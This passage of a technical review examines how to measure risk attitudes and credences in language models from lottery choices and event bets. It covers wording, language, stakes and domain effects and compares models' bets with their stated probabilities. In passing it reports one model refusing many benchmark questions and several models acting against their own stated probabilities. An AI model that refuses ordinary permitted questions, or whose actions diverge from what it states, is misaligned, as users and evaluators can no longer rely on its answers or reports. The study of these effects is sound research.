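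When the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested reasoned before answering, the average position effect grew in size, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. With reasoning, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 in Gemma 2. An r measured from immediate answers may therefore not apply to an agent that reasons first.

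The independence test adds a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two. Gemma 4's index of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between the original two, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s 0.920 to a change of about 18%. But the same change in utility lowers the index more for models with a high κ, because their log-odds move further. Dividing by κ gives a shift equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, which reverses their order. Researchers who want to measure r can avoid the effect of a third option by offering only two at a time.

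### Training a model to a known risk attitude

A researcher can try to train a chosen risk attitude into a language model and then check whether an estimator recovers it, which is impossible with human subjects because nobody knows their true risk attitudes. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), adjusting the weights by further training, one toward a β of 0.0001 and the other toward 0.0045. The training penalised the squared difference between the model's score gap and the target gap, κ(Δμ - βΔR). It also penalised position effects, answers other than the letters on offer, and changes in the odds when a third option was added.

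On portfolio pairs that the models had not seen in training, the estimator gave 0.000087 (standard error 0.000003) and 0.004560 (0.000017), which differ from the targets by 13% and 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report give intervals of 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.004527 to 0.004593, and neither contains its target. The training may have missed the targets slightly, or the estimator may be slightly off.

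The check is also easy to pass, because the training and the estimator assume the same quadratic utility. It shows that the estimator works when that assumption is true, but not how well quadratic utility describes a model without this training. A harder check would train a model to have a utility function of another shape and measure how far off the estimate is. For joint estimation, researchers could train a model to have a chosen r and credence, then test whether lottery choices and event bets recover both.

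### When more risk aversion predicts riskier choices

Buchanan and Foster chose a utility that is linear in β partly to avoid a problem with the more common function that uses r. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) compares a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. An agent prefers the gamble if r is below 0.19 and the $5 if r is higher, so the probability of gambling should fall steadily as r rises. The middle column of the table shows the softmax rule's predictions when λ is 1 and the utilities are on their original scale.

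| r | Chance of gambling, original scale, λ = 1 | Chance of gambling, $1 worth 0 and $60 worth 1, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 58% |
| 0.19 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | under 1% |
| 5 | 44% | under 1% |

Above r = 0.75, the predicted chance of gambling rises again. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) explains that as r grows, the expected utility of every option shrinks toward zero, so the differences between them become small relative to the noise and the choice approaches a coin toss. An agent who gambles a third of the time could therefore have an r of 0.32 or of 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem affects every pair of gambles that r can rank, and that it begins at a lower r when the prizes are larger.

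The resulting bias can be considerable. Apesteguia and Ballester's alternative adds the noise to r instead of to the utilities, so a higher r always means less gambling. In data on 253 Danish adults, the usual model gives an r of 0.66 and the alternative gives 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the two estimates are 1.46 and 1.87.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, consider the criticism valid but too sweeping, since some gambles are poor tests of risk aversion. They note that estimating the noise along with r reduces the problem, because the noise term can absorb part of the change in scale. Forcing agents with different risk attitudes to share one noise term makes it worse. When they did this with Danish data, it compressed the individual estimates of r into a narrow range. A study that compares language models should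 therefore give each model its own λ, also because κ varies 40-fold among Buchanan and Foster's models.

In the portfolio task, the utility gap is Δμ - βΔR. It falls linearly as β rises, so the probability of choosing the riskier portfolio also falls steadily if κ is fixed. The drawback is that, under this utility function, extra money eventually lowers utility.

A design with constant relative risk aversion can avoid the problem by fixing the utilities of the worst and best prizes at 0 and 1, as the last column of the table does. The gamble is then worth 0.1 for every r, while the value of the sure $5 rises toward 1 as r increases. Dividing by the utility range, as the election study does, has the same effect. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that this fails for some gambles when a pair involves more than three different prizes, but a choice between a $100 ticket and a sure amount involves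 only $0, the sure amount and $100. With this scaling, the log-odds of taking the cash rise steadily with r for r below 1.

### What counts as an independent observation

Each closed model made up to 16,000 choices in the estimation task, 20 for each of 800 questions. Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to answer A to it, but no information about how the model would answer a different question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that repeated answers in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's output, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Treating them as if they were makes confidence intervals too narrow.

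*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, shows how much this can matter. It collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, and the standard formula for clustered data divides the sample size by

1 + (25.2 - 1) × 0.171 = 5.1

Responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. At that correlation, even unlimited responses to the same 350 prompts would carry no more information than about 2,050 independent ones (350/0.171). These responses came from eight model versions under three sets of instructions. Repeated responses from a single model with the same instructions would probably be more alike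 and carry less information.

The open models in the portfolio task have no sampling error, because the same prompt always gives the same scores. Their standard errors reflect only how far the scores depart from the fitted utility within one wording. β varies much more across wordings. For Gemma 2, the three estimates are 0.0079, 0.0065 and 0.0051. Treating them as independent observations gives a mean of 0.0065 with a standard error of 0.0008, about eight times the one reported for the main wording. With only three wordings, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.0030 to 0.0099, and includes the main estimate of every other model except Ministral. So for most of the open models, the ranking by risk aversion depends on the wording.

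If r varies between wordings with variance s², and a single draw adds sampling variance e², the average over K wordings with n draws each has variance

s²/K + e²/(Kn)

More draws shrink only the second term. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning a study around the number of distinct prompts rather than the number of responses. Several draws per wording are still useful with a closed model. With only one draw, sampling noise looks like an effect of wording, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds this flaw in the design of most studies of prompting.

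The wordings must also keep the task, its content and the answer format constant, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires. The paper treats temperature and the choice of model as settings whose effects cannot be averaged out by adding prompts.

A precise average of r may not be enough to correct a bet. If r has a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings, testing 25 wordings would reduce the standard error of the average to 0.04. But an event bet in a new wording has its own r, which typically differs from the average by 0.2, and that difference moves the credence for the $40 ticket by about 0.12. Researchers can reduce this error by writing the lotteries and the event bets in the same wordings and estimating r separately for each wording, provided that a change of wording shifts r equally in both tasks.

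## How risk attitudes change with wording, language and domain

Suppose r is 0.2 in a model's lottery choices but 0.6 in its bets on events. If the model values the ticket on E at $40, an analyst who corrects with the lottery value of r would estimate its credence in E as 0.4^0.8, or 0.48. Its true credence is 0.4^0.4, or 0.69. The analyst would conclude that the model assigns E a probability slightly below one half, when it actually assigns E more than twice the probability of not-E.

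If c is the valuation as a fraction of the prize, the error follows from

estimated credence / true credence = c^(r_bets - r_lotteries)

For a given ticket, the percentage change in the estimate depends only on the gap between the two values of r. A gap of 0.4 lowers the estimate by 60% for a ticket valued at $10, by 31% for one valued at $40, and by 4% for one valued at $90.

To measure this gap directly, a researcher would need to estimate a model's r from event bets as well as lottery choices. The studies below instead used questions with stated probabilities, and they show how much r changes with the wording, role, stakes or setting. If r already differs between two lotteries that are described differently, an analyst has little reason to expect the same r in a bet on an election.

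### Wording and answer format

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran the widest set of tests in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They note that most earlier studies, including *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* by Liu and colleagues (2025), looked only at hypothetical financial choices. In their basic question, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They asked each version of the question 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, which is 10 tokens for a risk-neutral agent.

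They then varied features that should not matter. They changed the answer format and the order of the options, and showed the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. They also rewrote the question in 37 ways, for example in legal language or as a table, and tested the effect of 31 extra sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table shows the largest resulting difference in the certainty equivalent, in tokens.

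| Model | Rewritten question | Added sentence | Order | Amounts together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four models barely react to changes in wording. Opus 5 reacts the most, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the most stable. Its figure is the largest of the four, and a larger figure means that the certainty equivalents lie further apart. The first two columns leave out the 20% of versions that varied most, so an occasional wording could still have a large effect.

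Mikaelson and colleagues do not estimate r, because they find no support in the literature for a single stable utility function. They report u, the position of the certainty equivalent between the worst prize (0) and the best (1). For an even chance of a top prize or nothing, this position converts directly:

r = 1 - ln(2)/ln(1/u)

A certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens gives r = 0.07, and one of 8 tokens gives r = 0.24. The difference of 1.46 tokens for Opus 5 therefore corresponds to about 0.18 in r, enough to change the credence for the $40 ticket by about 0.07. But the scale is coarse, so a model that accepts a sure 10 tokens and rejects a sure 9 gets an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.5, although its r could be anything from 0 to 0.13.

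OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward risk neutrality, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and have become less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because newer models calculate the expected value and follow it, and the result doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. Consistent with this, older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

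The method used to elicit a preference can matter more than the wording of the question. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) mapped Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's preferences over gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 in two ways. One map used 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, and the other used the most the model said it would pay for each gamble if it started with $100. The two maps differed sharply, and the one based on choices had finer gradations, but even that map did not resemble what expected utility theory predicts.

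Some difference between prices and choices would arise even in a perfectly consistent agent. An agent with r = 0.5 finds $25 for sure exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100. If it starts with $100 and counts that money in its utility, it will pay up to $43.75 for the same gamble, because

√100 = 0.5 √156.25 + 0.5 √56.25

An analyst who treats the buying price of $43.75 as the certainty equivalent will estimate r at 0.16 instead of 0.5. A researcher who uses buying prices for the lotteries and choices for the event bets should therefore model the difference between the two methods.

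Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B shows a more extreme effect of format. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing was 9.5 tokens. In another, which used the same kind of gamble in dollars, it always took the sure amount, even the smallest one offered. They plausibly treat the second result as a failure to do the task. Either way, an r estimated from one experiment would be useless for correcting bets made in the other.

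### Instructions, beneficiaries and language

Telling a model to be bold or careful changes its answers more than switching to another model does. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open-weight models a 13-question risk questionnaire from personal finance, in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. With a neutral prompt, the models scored between 22.7 and 27.8. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.9 with a cautious prompt and 44.6 with an aggressive one. The smallest such change, 8.4 points in Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, was still larger than the 5.1-point range between models under the neutral prompt. A system prompt that tells an agent to "protect the client's money" could have a similar effect, so a researcher should also include that prompt when asking the agent the lottery questions.

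Naming a different beneficiary can also change a model's choice. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose tokens for themselves, for another AI, or for a person whose preferences the models had to estimate. Five models chose differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. Opus 5's certainty equivalents were 9.10 and 7.98, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 for all three beneficiaries.

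The researchers then gave the tokens a use. More tokens gave the model more computing power, steered its future answers more strongly toward helpful behaviour, or earned the person $10 each. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes that followed, 18 were toward caution. The largest was 1.18 tokens, in Opus 5 when it chose for another AI. So a battery that uses meaningless points for the lotteries and dollars for the event bets may well underestimate the r behind the bets.

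In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini role-play as real survey respondents. Each prompt gave a person's city, age, gender, education and income, followed by the nine or ten lottery questions the person had answered. The models answered each question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer to estimate r.

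| City and number of respondents | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | | 0.64 | |
| Hong Kong, 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka, 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | | 0.80 | |
| Nanjing, 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Language had its largest effect on GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing, where Chinese raised r from 0.36 to 0.95. The Nanjing survey used the prizes from Holt and Laury's list, so these values correspond to about five and seven safe choices out of ten. A difference of two choices is enough to raise the corrected credence for the $40 ticket from 0.55 to 0.96. But Chinese raised GPT-4o's r by only 0.03 for Hong Kong, and it lowered o1-mini's r.

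Song and colleagues attribute the poorer match with people to training data that is mostly English, but they did not test this explanation. Their results also cannot show how much of the difference between cities comes from the persona, because the surveys used different lotteries. Hong Kong's questions had the same odds as Sydney's, but every prize was 100 times larger.

### Stakes

For an agent with a constant r, multiplying every prize by the same number does not change its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that paid half or one and a half times their average, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. They measured the risk premium, the share of the average payoff that a model gives up for certainty. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% in Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (equivalent to r rising from about 0.4 to 1.1), from 10% to 24% in Claude Sonnet 5 (r from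 about 0.7 to 1.9), and from zero to 8% in GPT-5.6 Sol (r from about 0 to 0.6).

The models that looked risk neutral over 20 tokens are thus not risk neutral over large sums. The higher values of r also cannot correct the $40 ticket for risk attitude. When r is 1 or more, the utility of winning nothing is minus infinity, so a ticket that might pay nothing is worthless unless the agent is certain of E. Lotteries that match the bets in size should therefore include some that might pay nothing.

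Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick kept premiums within 4% at every stake. But in a separate experiment with bare gambles between nothing and a top prize, Llama's r rose from 0.19 when the prize was $8 to 0.41 when it was $400. The first experiment's prompt included the gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged Llama to follow it. Whether stakes appear to matter can therefore depend on the format.

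### Domain

A scenario usually changes the prizes along with the story. To separate the two effects, Mikaelson and colleagues measured each model's position u on gambles without a story, using 16 combinations of average payoff and spread. They used these measurements to predict u for a gamble with the same numbers as each scenario, and treated any difference between the predicted u and the u measured in the scenario as the effect of the story.

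Sonnet 5 showed no clear effect in any of the 13 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each showed a clear effect in one scenario, where the model manages a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine scenarios. The largest change was 0.44 of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, in the scenario where the prize was the model's own freedom to act without human review.

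In that scenario, a risky framework lets the model make either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions independently, with equal probability. In one answer, Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14. An agent with constant r would need an r of about 3 to make that choice. Opus 5 explained it differently, writing that it doesn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that is the real reason, which the explanation alone can't establish, the choice reflects how Opus 5 values independence and is weak evidence about its attitude to risk. Bets with dollar prizes avoid most of this ambiguity.

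The pension scenario does involve money, and it shows how loosely r can be defined. One fund returns a fixed rate every year for ten years. The other returns either 12% or 2% a year, with equal chances. When the fixed rate was 5%, Opus 5 chose the safe fund in one answer and cited an r of about 5. In another it chose the risky fund and claimed that even an r of 10 would favour it. Both calculations can be right, because Opus 5 treated different things as the prize in the two answers. Any r above about 2.8 favours the safe fund if it is applied to wealth after ten years, but r has to exceed about 19 if it is applied to the growth in a single year.

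Stories affected older models more often, changing the certainty equivalent in 65 of 131 usable tests of seven older models, compared with 43 of 141 for their successors. To find out why, Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value. The older models had mostly calculated the expected value correctly but chosen according to the story instead. Among the choices that followed expected value, the share explained without regard to the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

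Newer models may not treat event bets the way they treat lottery questions, which supply the probabilities needed to calculate expected value. In a bet on an election, the model must estimate the probability itself, and it may instead rely on familiar advice about betting prudently. The pension scenario suggests this could happen, since familiar advice influenced even models that otherwise followed expected value. If newer models did treat both kinds of question the same way, their r would be close to zero on modest stakes, and their raw valuations would already equal their credences.

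Evidence from training and from inside the models also only partly supports a single risk attitude. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on lottery choices generated from chosen utility functions. On a separate questionnaire, this changed the models' willingness to take financial risks much more than ethical, social, recreational or health risks.

Zhu and colleagues studied Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used regression to find a direction in those activations that tracked the model's preferences among lotteries. Pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma either more or less willing to gamble, and it also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities are, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. Some of what drives lottery choices therefore extends to other settings. The result is mixed for joint estimation,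 because the same internal change affected both the willingness to take risks and the judgement of how risky something is. A change of prompt that worked similarly could shift r and π together.

### Which shifts are large

The next table shows several of these changes on one scale. The values of r for tokens and dollars were calculated from Mikaelson and colleagues' results using the formula above, and those for language come from Song and colleagues.

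| Comparison | Model | r | Credence for the $40 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range between models, choosing tokens for themselves | Nine models | -0.07 to 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Range between models, top prize $8 | Eight models | 0.07 to 0.35 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Choosing for itself, then for a person | Claude Opus 5 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Choosing for itself, then for a person | Kimi K3 | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.42 to 0.51 |
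| Top prize $8, then $400 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Top prize $8, then $400 | GLM-5.2 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| English, then Chinese | GPT-4o, Nanjing | 0.36 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| English, then Chinese | o1-mini, Nanjing | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Beneficiary or top prize | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 throughout | 0.43 |

Changing the beneficiary shifts Kimi K3's r by slightly more than the full range across models on the same task. Changing the stakes has a similarly large effect on GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI. An analyst can therefore test whether r is stable for a particular model, but the question is too broad for language models as a group. So far, r has been stable for GPT-5.6 Sol over modest sums.

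### Lotteries in the same setting as the bets

The most direct remedy is to match the whole setting of the two tasks, as well as the wording as advised earlier. For example, if a model acts for a hospital and bets on whether a drug trial will succeed, the matched lottery keeps the hospital, the prizes, the order of the options and the answer format, but replaces the trial with a random draw with a stated probability. Any effect of those shared features on r is then present in both the lottery and the bet.

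Matching the prizes matters as much as matching the story, because narrow gambles measure r badly. In the bare-gamble experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol always switched at the first sure amount below the expected value. This gives r = 0.07 when the gamble pays double the average or nothing. When the two prizes are only 15% above and below the average, the same behaviour gives an r of about 0.56, because the gap between neighbouring sure amounts is much larger relative to the risk.

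The stated probability is the one feature that matching cannot remove. A researcher might try to describe the odds in words, so that the model has no numerical odds to calculate with. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied how people handle such descriptions, using 1,000 choice problems with about 31 people answering each. A fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted the choices best, and predictions built on features from a behavioural theory did worst. With numerical lotteries, combining that theory with machine learning predicted choices better than fine-tuning alone. People may therefore choose differently when the odds are in words instead of numbers. Verbal odds also create a problem for joint estimation, because the agent must guess the probability. The lottery then becomes another event bet and can no longer determine r independently.

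Some models may not answer the matched questions. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so many of them, including every question about tokens for itself. It refused the question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An r estimated from the remaining answers would reflect an unrepresentative selection of choices.

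### Letting r vary in the model

When the bets cover many domains and wordings, separate lotteries for every combination may be impractical. A hierarchical model estimates them together. For domain j and wording k, it sets

r_jk = r̄ + d_j + w_k

where r̄ is the model's average, and the domain effects d_j and wording effects w_k come from distributions whose spread the analyst also estimates. Mikaelson and colleagues give some support for adding effects in this way. For Gemini, switching from its own tokens to a person's lowered the certainty equivalent by 0.39 tokens, attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, and doing both lowered it by 1.06.

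The estimate for each domain then combines the results from its own lotteries with the overall average. Suppose r has a standard deviation of 0.2 between domains, and one domain's lotteries give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1. Those lotteries get 80% of the weight, so if the overall average is 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.54.

A domain without any lotteries gets the average effect of context, with a wide interval. Across all of Opus 5's scenarios and token questions, the average effect of context on u is -0.094, with a 95% interval from -0.150 to -0.038. That interval is for the average, and if it covers 21 settings, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 between them. On a gamble between a top prize and nothing, a shift of that size would raise Opus 5's r from about 0.18 to 0.41, and the credence for the $40 ticket from 0.47 to 0.58.

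The effects may also not follow a bell curve. Opus 5 hardly reacted to eight of the settings and became much more cautious in a few others. Data from only a handful of domains would not reveal such a pattern, and a statistical model that assumes a bell curve would understate the risk of a large error in a new domain.

The hierarchical model still assumes that r is the same for lotteries and event bets in the same domain. An analyst can relax this assumption by adding an offset δ to r for event bets, but lottery choices contain no information about δ. A wide prior on δ therefore makes the credence estimate more uncertain.

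### Reporting a range

When r is not known precisely, an analyst can report the credence for each plausible value of r. For r between 0.2 and 0.6, the $40 ticket implies a credence of 0.48 to 0.69, a $90 ticket 0.92 to 0.96, and a $10 ticket 0.16 to 0.40. Bets with narrower ranges are more informative about the credence.

Reporting the r at which a conclusion changes is often more useful. The $40 ticket implies that the agent considers E more likely than not if r is above 0.24. Opus 5 had an r of 0.12 when choosing for itself and 0.25 when choosing for a person, so the conclusion would hold only when it was choosing for a person.

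Comparisons between events are safer as long as r is the same for both. If a model values one ticket at $40 and another at $30, its credence in the first event is higher, whatever the shared value of r. The ranking can reverse when the bets belong to different domains, because r may then differ. With r = 0.2 for the first bet and 0.6 for the second, the same valuations imply credences of 0.48 and 0.62.

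A range for the risk parameter r that comes from lotteries in one language and one format can exclude the value that applies to the bets.

### Checking with bets on both sides

Bets on both E and not-E can show whether the r from the lotteries fits the bets. Suppose an agent has r = 0.5 and a credence of 0.632 in E. It values a bet that pays $100 if E at $40, and one that pays $100 if not-E at $13.50. Correcting these values with r = 0.5 gives credences of 0.63 and 0.37, which sum to 1. If the lotteries had given r = 0.2, the corrected credences would be 0.48 and 0.20, which sum to 0.68.

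Near r = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in r changes the sum by about 0.13. With 25 lottery choices, 25 well-placed choices for each ticket and a sensitivity λ of 14, the standard error of the sum is about 0.07, so the smallest gap in r that the check can detect is about 0.1.

Ambiguity aversion can also push the sum below 1, as in the earlier example of two tickets valued at $16 each. The agent values both tickets less because it dislikes their unknown odds, and even a correct r does not account for that. In each case below, the true credence in E is 0.632 and the agent bets with r = 0.5. The last two columns show the estimate repaired either by changing r until the sum is 1 or by dividing both credences by their sum.

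| Cause | Values of the two tickets | r from lotteries | Sum | Credence after changing r | Credence after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r differs between tasks | $40 and $13.50 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguity aversion, weight π^1.5 | $25 and $5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguity aversion, weight 0.8π | $26 and $9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Changing r recovers the right credence in the first two cases, but in the second the resulting estimate of r, 0.67, is wrong. With these tickets, a different r and a weight of π^1.5 both raise the credence to a power, so we cannot tell from the bets which one applies, and the same correction works for both. In the third case, dividing by the sum is correct.

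Pairs of bets on other events can help an analyst choose between changing r and dividing. If the cause is a gap in r as in the first row, the sum is 0.66 for an event with a credence of 0.5 and 0.93 for one with a credence of 0.95. A shortfall that shrinks like this as the credence moves away from 0.5 favours changing r. Under a constant weight of 0.8π, the sum is 0.80 for both events, so a constant shortfall favours dividing.

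Both repairs assume that the model's credences in E and not-E sum to 1. But a language model that answers the two questions in separate conversations may hold inconsistent beliefs, and forcing the sum to 1 would hide the inconsistency.

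## Bets and clinical decisions compared with stated probabilities

A simple way to check a credence inferred from bets is to ask the model for a probability and see whether the two agree. Researchers have compared the probabilities language models state with the bets the models place on future events and with the medical diagnoses they make, in both cases without estimating a risk attitude.

### Bets at market odds

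Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Their paper, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, first appeared as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*.

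The researchers first obtained each model's probability without showing it the market odds. In one version, the model wrote the probability out. In the other, it answered only "T" or "F", and the researchers computed the probability from the scores of those two tokens. In a separate prompt, they gave the model an imaginary $100 and the market's probability, and it had to bet on Yes or No at odds matching that probability. They instructed it to form its own estimate first and then maximise either linear utility (r = 0) or logarithmic utility (r = 1).

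A model that acts on its stated probability should bet on Yes when that probability is above the market's and on No when it is below. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility function and elicitation method, and the GPT models bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time. Yet each model mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, with a correlation of about 0.9.

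Pal and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability does not fully explain how well its bets match its beliefs. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between accuracy and betting consistency ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. With only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the data cannot show whether stronger models are more consistent.

### What risk aversion can and cannot explain

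Risk aversion can make a coherent agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.60 in E and must choose between a ticket that pays $100 if E occurs and a sure $50. The ticket is worth $60 on average, but an agent with constant relative risk aversion r takes the $50 if 0.5^(1-r) is above 0.60, which happens when r exceeds about 0.26. An observer who ignores risk aversion would think that the agent doesn't believe its own forecast.

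The task that Pal and colleagues set does not allow this explanation for a bet on the wrong side, because it offers no sure alternative. At a market probability of m, the best bet for an agent with constant r above 0 satisfies

(wealth if Yes)/(wealth if No) = [π(1-m)/((1-π)m)]^(1/r)

When π is above m, the right-hand side is above 1 for every positive r, so the agent bets on Yes. Risk aversion affects only the size of the bet. The table shows this for a market probability of 0.50.

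| r | Best bet at a credence of 0.60 | Credence implied by a $20 bet on Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 on Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | $38 on Yes | 0.55 |
| 1 | $20 on Yes | 0.60 |
| 2 | $10 on Yes | 0.69 |

A strong taste for risk could lead an agent to bet on the wrong side. If the market probability is 0.25 and the agent's credence is 0.20, a bet on No is favourable, but an agent with r below -0.26 would put everything on Yes for the chance of winning $400. Risk-seeking is unlikely to be the main cause of such bets, since Buchanan and Foster found both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to be risk averse.

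Because the prompt requires a bet, ambiguity aversion can also change which side the agent bets on. Suppose the market probability of Yes is 0.30, and an agent has a credence of 0.35 and weights a chance π as π^1.5. It values a dollar staked on Yes at $0.69 and a dollar staked on No at $0.75, so it bets on No even though its credence in Yes is above the market probability. At this market probability and weighting, the side changes only for credences between 0.30 and 0.36.

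Noisy estimates could explain more of the mismatch. Suppose a model forms a new estimate each time, averaging 5 points above the market with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its stated probability and the estimate behind its bet would then fall on opposite sides of the market 43% of the time. But this kind of noise cannot produce a mismatch rate above 50%, because the two estimates come from the same distribution. The GPT models' results therefore require a systematic difference between the two prompts.

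One possible cause is the example in the forecasting prompt that Pal and colleagues published, which illustrates logarithmic utility with a bet of $18.30 on Yes. A model that tended to copy the example would keep choosing Yes, whatever probability it had stated. Changing the example to a bet on No for half the questions would test this.

### Recovering a credence from the size of a bet

Joint estimation could use the size of each bet as well as which side the model took. Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on a fair coin, with market probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of heads is known, so these are lottery choices in nearly the same format as the event bets. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount under both utility functions, so they could follow the instruction to use r = 1.

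If they also followed it on the forecasting questions, the bets reveal credences directly. Under logarithmic utility, a bet of a fraction s of the money on No implies

π = m(1-s)

For example, a bet of $20 on No at a market probability of 0.454 implies a credence of 0.36. If the model had stated 0.60, the gap would be 24 points. In a count of wrong-side bets, this bet would count the same as one with a gap of 2 points.

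The weaker models' bets would be harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini, for instance, missed the right amount under logarithmic utility by $8 in one coin toss and $21 in the other. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, because one of its two examples is wrong. It gives the best bet on No as $13.30, instead of $40, when the agent's probability of Yes is 0.15 and the market's is 0.25.

A different mismatch between stated confidence and decisions appears when models can decline to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when the stated penalty for a mistake was high, though they would have done better by abstaining when their stated confidence was low. Risk aversion would make a model abstain more, so correcting for it would make this behaviour look even less consistent with the model's stated confidence.

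### Testing stated probabilities without a utility function

A doctor who orders treatment at a 10% chance of disease may think that missing a case is very harmful. A researcher would normally need to know how a model values each outcome to judge whether it acts on its stated probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two tests that work for any utility function that depends only on the action and the outcome.

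The first test checks whether the model's action carries information about the outcome beyond its stated probability. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each patient in a large group. If 40% of those it diagnoses turn out to have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions contain information missing from the stated probability. Risk aversion can't explain this result, because it may raise the probability at which the model makes a diagnosis but doesn't help it distinguish between two patients with the same credence. Yamin and colleagues prove that this also holds for agents who distort probabilities or dislike losses.

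The second test asks whether choices shift in order as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the chance of a diagnosis should never fall. A third action complicates this, because a model may defer more often as the probability goes from low to middling and less often as it goes from middling to high. Each action a therefore gets a number d_a, equal to its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. If q_a(p) is the share of choices that go to action a at a stated probability p, then the sum

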